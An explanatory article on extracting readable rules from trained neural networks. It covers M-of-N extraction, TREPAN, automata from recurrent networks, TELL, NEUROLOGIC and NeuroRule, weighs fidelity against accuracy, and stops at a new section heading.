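# Rule extraction from neural networks, and training methods that lead networks to behave like rules

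## What it means to read a neural network as rules

Rule extraction is the practice of stating what a trained neural network does as explicit rules, such as "if the applicant has missed two payments and has no savings, the network outputs *refuse*". A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a training program sets by making many small corrections over a collection of examples. The trained function often predicts well, but a person who reads its constants, thousands of them in a small network and billions in a large one, learns almost nothing about which inputs lead to which outputs. Researchers have been trying to extract rules from networks since the late 1980s. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and counted 81 distinct methods, most of them suited to networks with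 few layers.

Much of the demand for rules comes from people who have to answer for a network's decisions. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) points out that European data protection law entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A list of weights hardly meets that description. Rules are also easier to correct. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) stresses that an expert who finds a biased condition in a rule set can simply delete it. In a network, it is usually impossible to tell which weights to change for the same effect. For a self-driving car or a power grid, people want a statement proven to hold on every possible input, including those nobody has tried.

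Occasionally, researchers learn something about the data from the extracted rules. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik built known biological rules into a network, trained it to recognise promoters (the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), and then turned its 3,000 links back into a short table of rules. After training, the network no longer used a large part of the original biology. A purely symbolic program for refining rules dropped the same parts, so Towell and Shavlik took the omission as evidence about the data rather than a quirk of their method.

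### Neurons, weights and training

The building block of a network is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a constant (the weight of that input), adds up the products together with one further constant, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function, the activation function $\sigma$:

$$\text{output} = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Common choices for $\sigma$ include the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any total $z$ to a value between 0 and 1, and the rectifier, or ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which replaces negative totals with zero. The step function outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input data, each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the result. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and their neurons are called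 hidden units.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common loss is the average squared difference between the network's output and the right answer over all training examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that weight rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is a small constant. It then recomputes the slopes and repeats, often many thousands of times, and nothing in this procedure favours weights that a person could read.

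### A single neuron as a rule

The threshold unit, a neuron with a step activation, is the easiest kind to read as a logical rule. Suppose it has three inputs a, b and c, each 0 or 1, with every weight equal to 1 and a threshold of 1.5 (equivalently, a bias of −1.5). The weighted sum counts the inputs that equal 1, so the unit outputs 1 when at least two of them do. This is the rule (a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c), which agrees with the unit on all eight possible inputs.

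A unit with untidy weights can still follow a simple rule. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a threshold unit with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 on inputs A, B and C and a threshold of 0.52. Checking all eight cases shows that the unit outputs 1 when C is 0 and at least one of A and B is 1, or when all three are 1. This is again a two-out-of-three rule, now over A, B and "not C", and weights of 1, 1 and −1 with a threshold of 1 give the same rule. Towell and Shavlik work through a larger unit, with three weights near 6, four weights near 1 and a threshold of 10.9. Averaging the weights within each group gives 6.1 and 1.1. One large weight plus all four small ones add up to 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two large weights alone add up to 12.2. The inputs with small weights therefore never change the output,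 and the unit reduces to "at least 2 of A, C and F".

Ordinary units are harder, mostly because their outputs are graded. Take weights 0.83, −0.12 and 2.4 with a bias of −0.75 and a sigmoid activation, and set this unit beside the threshold unit with weights 1, 1 and 1:

| a, b, c | Threshold unit (1, 1, 1; threshold 1.5) | Sigmoid unit (0.83, −0.12, 2.4; bias −0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
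| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.91 |

Rounding the last column at 0.5 gives a short rule, "c, or a without b". But the next layer multiplies the unrounded values by its own weights, so the difference between 0.52 and 0.92 may determine that layer's output, even though the rule treats both as true. The rule is also sensitive to small changes in the bias. Raising the bias from −0.75 to −0.70 changes the rule to "a or c", and lowering it to −0.85 leaves only "c". If the inputs can take any real value, no finite table can list every case, and the shortest exact description of the unit may be the original inequality.

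Reading a unit as rules also gets harder as the number of inputs grows. A unit with n binary inputs has 2ⁿ input combinations, and finding a compact logical form for it is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every case as n grows. Shi and colleagues give two upper bounds on the size of a decision diagram (a flow chart of yes-or-no tests) for one threshold unit, and the gap between them is one good reason to want whole-number weights. The bound is of the order of $2^{n/2}$ nodes for arbitrary real weights and $nW$ for whole-number weights, where $W$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. For 100 inputs, the first bound is about $10^{15}$ nodes, while the second is at most 20,000 if every weight is 1 or −1 and the threshold lies between −100 and 100.

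### The forms that rules take

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule about a network N as a statement $\varphi(x) \Rightarrow \psi(N(x))$. The rule holds if every input x that satisfies the condition $\varphi$ produces an output that satisfies $\psi$. The simplest if-then rules combine tests on single input variables, such as "x₁ lies between 1 and 2 and x₂ is at least 5". Oblique rules allow tests on a weighted sum of several variables, which makes them more flexible but harder to understand. Confirming that a rule holds for a given ReLU network is co-NP-complete, even for the simplest kind. A single counterexample refutes a rule and is quick to check, but no known method confirms a true rule quickly in all cases.

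A rule is only as readable as its conditions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, a system that derives rules from image-recognition networks. One rule classifies an image as a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink. The raw rules identify parts of the network only by number, as in "kitchen if 54 and not 3". A further step adds labels such as "bed" and "sink", which can be wrong even when the rule's logic is right.

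An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of its N listed conditions hold. The same rule can be written with "and" and "or", but the M-of-N form is much shorter. For example, "at least 5 of these 10" would take 252 and-clauses of five conditions each. M-of-N rules also suit threshold units with equal weights, which in effect count how many of their inputs are active.

A decision tree arranges tests in branches, so each path from the first test to a final answer is one if-then rule. For networks that process sequences, a natural form is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a table giving the next state for each incoming symbol. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) already cited research on extracting automata from recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier state back in as input.

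Formulas of many-valued logic can keep the graded values that ordinary logic has to round to true or false. In Łukasiewicz logic, truth runs from 0 to 1 and "x and y" has the value $\max(0, x+y-1)$. A neuron with weights 1 and 1, a bias of −1 and an activation that clips its total to the range from 0 to 1 computes exactly that function. Leandro (2026) builds on this match in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* to read formulas directly off networks with whole-number weights. The most expressive target is program code, which can also include loops and arithmetic.

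### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Three quantities serve to judge a rule set R against a network f. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be a set of test inputs with correct answers $y_1,\dots,y_N$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[R(x_i)=f(x_i)] \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[R(x_i)=y_i]$$

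Fidelity is the rules' agreement with the network, and accuracy is their agreement with the truth. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Kodavanti and colleagues, for instance, guide their search by agreement with the network but call it accuracy.

A decision tree extracted from a network can be nearly as accurate as the network and still often give different answers. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, extracted trees from networks trained on the promoter task. The networks were right on 90.6 percent of test examples and the trees on 87.6 percent, but tree and network agreed on only 85.7 percent. Since the task has just two possible answers, exactly one of them must be right whenever they disagree, so the network alone was right on nearly 9 percent of the examples and the tree alone on nearly 6 percent. The tree could therefore replace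 the network as a classifier with little loss of accuracy, but as a description of what the network does, it is wrong in about one case in seven.

Size stands in for readability, which nobody can measure directly. Kodavanti and colleagues count the conditions in all the rules together:

$$\text{size}(R) = \sum_{r \in R} (\text{number of conditions in } r)$$

Craven and Shavlik measure a tree's size by counting its tests and, separately, the symbols in those tests, with N symbols for an M-of-N test. The size therefore depends on the rule language. For example, "at least 2 of a, b, c" has 3 symbols by their count, but 6 when written out with "and" and "or". Higher fidelity usually requires a larger set of rules. *NN2Rules* (2022) breaks a network down completely, which guarantees 100 percent fidelity. A shorter list taken from the same rules is easier to understand but no longer agrees with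 the network everywhere.

### Reading the weights or querying the network

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle sorted extraction methods by how much of the network's interior they use, and their terms are still used. A decompositional method finds a rule for each hidden and output unit, much as in the threshold examples, then substitutes the rules into one another until only inputs and outputs are left. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box. It records the network's outputs for a set of inputs and fits rules to the resulting pairs, as an ordinary learning program would do with data. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches, using some knowledge of the interior to help such a learning program.

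Analysing a network unit by unit can give an exact account, but it depends on units that behave roughly like switches, and the number of input combinations per unit can double with each additional input. Querying works on any network or other opaque classifier. It also provides an unlimited supply of labelled examples, which learning from data does not. Craven and Shavlik's method, for example, uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each test in a tree. However, querying alone cannot guarantee anything about inputs that were not queried.

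### Describing a network, or training one that is easy to describe

Besides describing a finished network, one can train a network so that its description is short, or even exact. For a finished network, one must check whether the rules are true of it, and for a network built to be readable, one must also check that it still does its job. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviews 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025. Of these, 79 extract knowledge from trained networks, 71 feed symbolic knowledge in during training, and 123 combine neural and symbolic parts in one design.

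Training for readability runs into a technical obstacle, which depends on how the training program adjusts the weights.

The standard way to train a neural network is backpropagation, which uses the chain rule to compute the exact gradient, working back from the output one layer at a time. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is a product of the slopes of everything between them. Logic is hard to train this way because a step function's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. For example, a threshold unit with two weights of 0.7, a threshold of 1.5 and two inputs equal to 1 has a sum of 1.4, so it outputs 0. If the right answer is 1, raising both weights to 0.76 would correct the error, but the gradient is zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. Rounding weights to whole numbers causes the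 same problem, as Leandro notes. Decision trees have it too, and Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, give this incompatibility with gradient training as a reason to build readable structure into networks instead. The usual solutions are to soften the step into a steep curve during training or to use a straight-through estimator, which computes outputs with the rounded values but computes the gradient as though there were no rounding.

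To compute a numerical gradient, the program changes a weight by a small amount h in each direction, runs the network both times and estimates the slope as $(L(w+h)-L(w-h))/2h$. This needs no formula for the derivative, so it works with any unit, including a step. The size of h matters, however. In the example just given, changing one weight by 0.01 leaves the output at 0, so the estimated slope is zero, while a change of 0.2 carries the sum past the threshold and shows which way to adjust the weight. The method requires extra runs of the network for every weight.

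In gradient-free search, the program makes a change without calculating a slope, measures the result, and keeps or discards the change. Simulated annealing works on one candidate and sometimes accepts a change for the worse to avoid getting stuck. Genetic search keeps a population of candidates and recombines the better ones. These methods can make changes for which a slope would make no sense, such as adding a neuron or turning "greater than" into "less than". Kodavanti and colleagues use genetic search in this way to change the rules themselves, leaving the network's weights unchanged. Gradient-free search is harder to use on large networks because there are many possible changes and a failed trial gives little information about which to try next.

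### Thrun's objection

In 1994, most methods for extracting rules turned each unit of a network into its own rule, which assumes that each unit stands for something. The computer scientist Sebastian Thrun argued that year, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, that this assumption is generally false. When a network's internal representation is distributed, a piece of information is spread over many hidden units, and a single unit has no clear logical meaning. For example, suppose one hidden unit computes a + b, another computes a − b, and the output unit adds the two. The result is 2a, so b has no effect on the output, yet anyone who reads the hidden units separately will find b in both of them.

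Towell and Shavlik had avoided the problem by starting from networks with meaningful units, and they acknowledged that randomly configured networks violate their method's assumptions. Thrun objected to building only networks with meaningful units, because this would exclude most existing networks and discourage the representations that researchers often credit for a network's success on new data.

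Thrun proposed leaving the units uninterpreted and proving each rule against the network as a whole. The test network had five hidden units and modelled the position of a robot arm, and the rules had to separate safe joint angles from those that would drive the arm into the table. Some rules were very simple. One classifies the arm as safe whenever the second joint angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3, and that rule alone covers 17.1 percent of all configurations. But covering most of the space took many rules. The first ten together covered 30.2 percent on average, and ten thousand covered 84.4 percent. Thrun concluded that compact and accurate rules may not exist for every network, and that networks may be "their own best description". Part of the shortfall comes from the form of the rules. Each condition was a range of values for a single joint, so each rule described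 a box, and no finite number of boxes can exactly fill a region with a curved edge.

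## Extracting rules from a network that is already trained

The methods that Thrun criticised search, one unit at a time, for the combinations of inputs that switch the unit on. Towell and Shavlik (1993) state the two assumptions behind these methods in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. The first is that every unit's output is close to 0 or 1, so that each link carries either its full weight or nothing. The second is that training leaves each unit's meaning roughly unchanged, because otherwise the extracted rules would have the wrong names. If both assumptions hold, rules can be extracted by searching through lists of weights.

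### Subset search

The simplest search lists every set of inputs that is enough to push the unit past its threshold, whatever the remaining inputs do. Take a unit A with a weight of 2 on each of B, C and D, a weight of −2 on E, and a threshold of 3. No single input is enough. B and C together contribute 4, but only while E is 0, because an active E would bring the total down to 2. B, C and D contribute 6, and the total is still 4 if E is active. The search returns four rules for A:

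- B and C and not E
- B and D and not E
- C and D and not E
- B and C and D

Subset search also finds "B and C and D and not E", but drops it as a special case of the other rules. A person reading the list may notice that the rules together amount to "at least 3 of B, C, D and not E". Subset search cannot produce that rule because its rules contain only "and", "or" and "not".

A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ sets to check, which is 16 in the example and about a million for 20 inputs. The promoter network has 228 inputs, and a unit connected to all of them would have about 4 × 10⁶⁸. In practice, researchers limit the search. In 1988, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule for a medical diagnosis network and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of its 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik's version instead limits the number of rules per unit. It first looks for sets of positive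 weights that pass the threshold, then looks for sets of negative weights that would cancel each one. On the promoter network it produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, which are hardly easier to read than the weights.

### The M-of-N algorithm

Towell and Shavlik's own method starts from a network that began life as rules. Their program KBANN turns a set of if-then rules into a network with one unit for each conclusion. It puts heavy weights on the links from a rule's conditions and adds many light links, so that training can bring in conditions the original rules left out. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to fit examples, and afterwards the weights into each unit tend to fall into loose groups. The algorithm turns these groups into rules in six steps:

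1. Group the links into each unit by weight. The program keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove the groups that do not matter. Some can never decide whether the total passes the threshold. The program tests the others by running every training example with a group's contribution set to zero, and removes the group if the unit never switches as a result.
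4. Refit the biases. The earlier steps alter the point at which a unit switches, so the program freezes the weights and retrains the biases alone, using a steeper sigmoid that behaves more like a step.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
6. Get rid of the weights where possible.

Suppose step 5 gives a unit that fires when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. The unit fires if at least two conditions from the first group are true (10.2), at least one from the first and two from the second (12.1), or all three from the second (10.5). Step 6 replaces the formula with three rules: "at least 2 of B, C, D, E", "at least 1 of B, C, D, E and at least 2 of X, Y, Z", and "X and Y and Z". If a formula would need more than five such rules, the program leaves it unchanged.

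The method is faster than subset search because it treats the members of a group as interchangeable. Towell and Shavlik estimate that its running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of links per unit, while that of subset search grows exponentially. However, the final rules only approximate the original network, although they describe the averaged and pruned network exactly.

### Results on DNA

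In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik tested the algorithm on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to identify which of 106 stretches of DNA were promoters. Half were, but the rules from the biological literature recognised none of them and so scored 50 percent. The second was to find splice junctions, the borders between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when making a protein. The rules from the literature for this task were right on 61 percent of examples.

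The M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the network on 99 percent of the promoter training examples and 93 percent of the splice-junction ones. The rules from subset search matched the network on 87 and 86 percent. On promoter examples not used in training, the M-of-N rules were also more accurate than those from three programs that learn rules without a network. On splice junctions they had no such advantage, and C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, was about as accurate.

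Fidelity was lower on the examples that the network got wrong, where the M-of-N rules agreed with the network 10 percent of the time for promoters and 31 percent for splice junctions. The extraction had removed most of the network's mistakes along with its small weights. This is useful if the rules will serve as a classifier, but an engineer could not use them to find most of the network's errors.

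The nine promoter rules are short enough to study. The original rules required every letter of a sequence to match, while the extracted ones accept partial matches, such as any three of five given letters. Towell and Shavlik suspect that the task suited their rule language. A promoter works if enough chemical bonds form between the DNA and a protein, and an M-of-N rule can express "enough of these". They had not tried the method on a wide range of problems, and it requires a network initially built from rules.

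### Growing a tree from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik dropped that requirement in 1995 with TREPAN, which only queries the network. It begins by replacing the labels of the training examples with the network's answers. It then grows a decision tree, and at each step splits the leaf n with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(n) is the agreement between tree and network on those inputs. A leaf that receives 20 percent of inputs and disagrees with the network on a tenth of them scores 0.02. TREPAN splits it before a leaf that is wrong half the time but receives only 2 percent of inputs, which scores 0.01.

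An ordinary tree program chooses the test for a split using the training examples that reach the leaf, but few examples reach leaves deep in the tree. When there are too few, TREPAN adds new inputs. It draws each variable at random from its distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to the leaf, and uses the network to classify the result. It picks the best single test, then tries to improve it by adding conditions, for instance by changing "2 of a, b" to "2 of a, b, c" or "3 of a, b, c". TREPAN doesn't split a leaf once it is very likely that nearly all inputs there belong to one class. In the experiments, the tree also stopped growing at 15 tests.

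| Task | Network accuracy (%) | C4.5 accuracy (%) | TREPAN accuracy (%) | TREPAN fidelity (%) | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

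On all four tasks, the extracted trees were more accurate than trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter task. So someone who wants a tree may do better by training a network first and extracting the tree from it. The networks were more accurate than either kind of tree.

One weakness of TREPAN is that it draws each variable separately when it generates inputs, ignoring how the variables are related. From a table of patients, it can generate a six-year-old with three children. The network still returns an answer for such an input, and the tree may use some of its 15 tests to reproduce that answer.

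### Automata from recurrent networks

For recurrent networks, which read sequences, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) extracted finite automata instead of trees. They used L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular string belongs to the language, which can be answered by running the network on the string. The second is whether a proposed automaton is right about every string, and if it is not, the answer must include a counterexample. No number of runs can confirm that a proposal is right about every string, so Weiss and colleagues built a second, rough automaton, whose states were regions of the network's internal states, and compared it with the proposal. Whenever the two automata disagreed about a string, they ran the network on it. If the proposal was wrong, they gave L* the string as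 a counterexample, and if the rough automaton was wrong, they divided the regions more finely. One network, trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses, had made no errors on its training and test strings, yet the comparison soon found strings that it misclassified. The method can still stop too early, because agreement between two approximations does not prove that either matches the network.

### Depth, and what querying gives up

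Reading weights becomes much harder as layers are added, mainly because the last step substitutes the rules for hidden units into the rules for the output. If an output rule requires three hidden units to be active, and each has ten alternative rules, substitution gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules about the layer below. If each of those rules mentions nine units, and each of those units also has ten rules, the next substitution turns each rule into a billion, before the program removes duplicates.

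Towell and Shavlik attribute most differences between the rules and the network to the combined effect of many links with small weights, which the rules omit. These errors build up because each further layer adds more omissions. Modern activation functions such as ReLU are also harder to convert into rules, because a unit's output is not simply on or off. *NN2Rules* handles this by treating each unit as a set of linear functions, each valid in its own region of the input space. But dividing the input space this way can split one general rule into several longer ones that each cover fewer inputs.

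Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, compared rule extraction methods on MAGIC, a data set for telling gamma rays from background particles in telescope images. ECLAIRE, which works through the network layer by layer, took 240 seconds and returned 392 clauses on average, with a fidelity of 87.4 percent. C5.0, a successor of C4.5 that they applied to the network as a whole, took 2 seconds and returned 58 clauses, with a fidelity of 85.4 percent. CGXPLAIN, a newer method that also works layer by layer, needed only about seven clauses to reach a fidelity of 91.5 percent.

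In the same comparison, C5.0 failed on a task whose inputs were ten numbers between 0 and 1. The right answer was 1 if exactly one of the first two numbers rounded to 1. The three methods that used the hidden layers agreed with the network on 90 to 92 percent of inputs, while C5.0 agreed on 53 percent, little better than guessing. Neither of the first two numbers helps predict the answer by itself, so a program that chooses one test at a time has no basis for starting with either. The network's hidden units had already combined the two numbers, and a method that ignores those units has to find the combination again.

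Querying can also miss rare behaviour. If a network misbehaves only when 20 binary inputs take one particular pattern, a random query has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it, and a thousand such queries will almost certainly miss it. The cause is in the weights, but people may not be able to recognise it there.

### TELL: weights that are easier to search

One recent method returns to subset search and restricts the network to shorten the search. *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) proposes a layer, TELL, in which every weight is positive and only the bias can be negative. Switching on another input can therefore never switch a unit off. Once a set of inputs is enough to switch the unit on, so is every larger set containing it, and the search can skip those larger sets.

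AIhub's *TELL* (2025), an explanation by the method's first author, gives an example of a unit with weights 5, 2 and 2 and a bias of −2.5. The program sorts the weights and starts with the largest. The first input contributes 5, which exceeds 2.5, so "x₁" is a rule and no other set containing x₁ needs checking. The second input contributes only 2, which is not enough alone, but the second and third together contribute 4. The full rule for the unit is therefore "x₁, or x₂ and x₃". If the inputs are 0 or 1, the sigmoid output is above 0.5 exactly when this rule holds.

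Sorting does not always help. With 20 equal weights and a threshold that takes ten of them to pass, the search has to list 184,756 smallest sufficient sets, although a single M-of-N rule could express the same condition. Because the weights must be positive, an input cannot count against the result unless the designer supplies its negation as a separate input. The restriction must also be imposed during training, so TELL cannot be used on a network that was already trained without it. However, Ragno and colleagues report closer agreement between outputs and rules than earlier methods achieved, at a similar accuracy.

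### NEUROLOGIC: rules about hidden activations

Geng and colleagues avoid substitution altogether by choosing one layer of a deep network and writing rules about its neurons. For a class c, such as "sad", and a neuron with activation z(x), they look for the threshold t that best separates inputs of that class, X_c, from all others, X_¬c. The measure is called purity:

$$\text{Purity}(t) = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : z(x) \ge t\}|}{|X_c|} + \frac{|\{x \in X_{\neg c} : z(x) < t\}|}{|X_{\neg c}|}$$

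A perfect neuron scores 2, and a neuron that is no better than chance scores about 1. Each of the highest-scoring neurons becomes a true-or-false condition of the form "the activation is at least t". Each training example of the class gives a pattern of true and false conditions, and the first version of the rule joins all these patterns with "or". A decision-tree program then shortens this rule.

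The last step explains the conditions in terms of the input. For tables of numbers, a second decision tree predicts from the raw variables whether each condition holds. For text, the program hides a word and checks whether a condition that was true becomes false. On MAGIC, the method reached a fidelity of 90.8 percent with six clauses.

The larger test used DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million weights, in a version already trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules based on the first layer classified 39 percent of tweets correctly, and rules based on the sixth classified 80.58 percent correctly, compared with 80.59 percent for the model itself. Geng and colleagues give no fidelity for this experiment, and with these scores the sixth-layer rules and the model could agree on as few as 61 percent of tweets if they made mistakes on different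 ones. The agreement is probably much higher than that, because the rules use the model's own final activations. This also limits the significance of the result, because the six layers have already sorted the tweets before the rules apply, and the rules replace only the short step from the last layer to the answer.

Much of the difficulty therefore lies in explaining the conditions. For sadness, the most important rule in the sixth layer responds to words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". When used to detect sad tweets, the resulting word list has an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard dictionary of emotional words. A score of 1 would mean finding every sad tweet with no false alarms. The list can hardly account for everything the model does with a sad tweet.

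### NeuroRule: evolving rules to match a network

In September 2026, Kodavanti and colleagues described NeuroRule, a system that evolves rule sets to imitate a network. It builds on EVOTER, an earlier program that evolves rule sets directly from labelled data. Each rule has the form "if these conditions all hold, then this class". A condition compares a variable with a constant or with another variable, and may multiply the variable by a number or raise it to a power. Each rule whose conditions hold adds its strength to the total for its class, and the rule set predicts the class with the largest total. A default rule covers inputs that no other rule applies to. The grammar allows conditions that are logically valid but would mean nothing to a doctor, such as "0.4 times cholesterol is greater than age squared".

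The search runs for 200 generations with a population of 100 rule sets. Crossover makes a new rule set from two parents by joining the top of one list to the bottom of the other, picking rules at random from both, or merging rules that predict the same class. Mutation can change a threshold or a comparison sign, add or remove a condition, or add, remove or reorder whole rules. The program throws away any mutation that produces a contradiction, such as requiring an age both below 20 and above 30.

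The basic version scores a rule set by its fidelity to the network. A second version also rewards conciseness, meaning fewer conditions. The two scores cannot simply be added, so a standard algorithm, NSGA-II, compares rule sets on both. One rule set beats another if it is at least as good on each score and better on one. Among the unbeaten rule sets, the algorithm preferentially selects those with few others at similar scores, which keeps both short and long rule sets in the population.

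Kodavanti and colleagues tested NeuroRule on public data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, using a network with two hidden layers for each dataset. They set aside the cases with extreme values and trained on the middle 80, 90 or 95 percent. This gave nine comparisons on typical inputs and nine on atypical ones.

Rewarding conciseness cut the average rule set from between 39 and 197 conditions to between 1.5 and 14. Accuracy on typical inputs fell slightly in about half the comparisons, but never changed by more than 2.3 percentage points in either direction. Kodavanti and colleagues chose one rule set from each run by its accuracy on typical inputs and then reported that same accuracy, which may make the results look slightly better than they are. With the conciseness reward, NeuroRule's rule sets were smaller than EVOTER's in six of nine cases, although the researchers describe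 them as consistently smaller.

The breast cancer rules averaged about two conditions each and were right on 92 to 96 percent of typical cases. This accuracy is probably due more to the data than to the method, since one or two thresholds can nearly solve the problem, which makes it an easy test of rule extraction. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic*, fitted an ordinary decision tree to a network for the same disease and obtained 14 rules with 89 percent accuracy. Removing all but four of the rules raised the accuracy to 92 percent.

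In a third experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues evolved rules without the original data. They drew every variable at random between its minimum and maximum and used the network to label the resulting inputs. Accuracy on typical inputs fell in all nine comparisons, by between 0.7 and 7.5 points. Kodavanti and colleagues suspect that the network is unreliable where it had few training examples, and that the rules faithfully copied it there. TREPAN's invented patients raise the same problem, but less severely, because TREPAN kept the distribution of each variable. The experiment may have been needlessly severe, because it used only as many invented inputs as there were original cases, although the network could have labelled any number.

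### Do the rules beat the network?

The NeuroRule paper claims that the rules are sometimes more accurate than the network they imitate, especially on atypical inputs. The table gives accuracy on those inputs in percent. "Concise" marks the versions with the second objective.

| Data and share used for training | Network | EVOTER | NeuroRule | EVOTER, concise | NeuroRule, concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
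| Breast cancer, 80% | 75.9 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 88.7 | 90.8 | 93.8 | 93.2 | 93.7 |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 98.7 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Heart disease, 80% | 77.7 | 84.2 | 82.9 | 84.9 | 84.8 |
| Heart disease, 90% | 74.4 | 81.5 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| Heart disease, 95% | 71.9 | 83.2 | 85.7 | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| Diabetes, 80% | 69.2 | 67.9 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 69.8 |
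| Diabetes, 90% | 69.7 | 68.8 | 70.6 | 70.9 | 70.7 |
| Diabetes, 95% | 71.7 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 71.2 |

NeuroRule beats the network in seven of the nine rows that test extrapolation, but in only one of nine on typical inputs. Alsowail and colleagues, who split their data in the usual way, also found the network ahead, with 94 percent against 92 on breast cancer and 77 against 73 on diabetes. The claim that NeuroRule does better than the network is therefore about extrapolation, where it gains 5 to 14 points on heart disease and about one point on diabetes.

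Kodavanti and colleagues think that the network helps by smoothing out errors in the original labels, which gives the rules a cleaner target. The results for the basic version fit this explanation fairly well, since EVOTER, which never sees the network, beats the network in only five rows. With the conciseness reward, however, EVOTER also beats the network in seven rows, and it is ahead of NeuroRule in five of the nine. The short rules' advantage over the network on unusual patients therefore does not seem to come from the network.

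A simpler explanation is that the networks were overfitted: they had learned accidental details of their training examples. In the first row, the network was right on every typical case but only 76 percent of atypical ones. The published settings list 100 passes through the data and none of the usual precautions against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights or stopping early. Towell and Shavlik had seen the same thing decades earlier. In their first experiments, the promoter rules were more accurate than the network. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the network caught up, while the rules' accuracy stayed about the same. They saw the effect again on artificial problems where they knew the true rule. In all but one case, the extracted rules needed fewer training examples than the network to get every possible input right, because extraction had removed low-weight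 links that reflected only coincidences.

The form of the rules may also help. A condition such as "area greater than t" gives the same result however large the area is, which is sensible if extreme measurements point the same way as moderately high ones, whereas a ReLU network's output continues along whatever slope it has learned. Chance will also have affected some rows. The breast cancer data contain 569 cases, so the 5 percent outside the middle would be about 28 patients, and each patient changes the score by about 3.5 percentage points. Deciding between these explanations would require repeating the comparison with a network trained to avoid overfitting, which Kodavanti and colleagues did not include.

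Even if the gains are real, rules that are more accurate than the network cannot describe it exactly. The tables report only accuracy, not fidelity (how often the rules agree with the network), but the accuracies put an upper limit on fidelity. In the first row, the rules are right on 90.9 percent of atypical cases and the network on 75.9 percent, so they must disagree on at least 15 percent of those cases.

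## Penalising networks that need a large decision tree to imitate them

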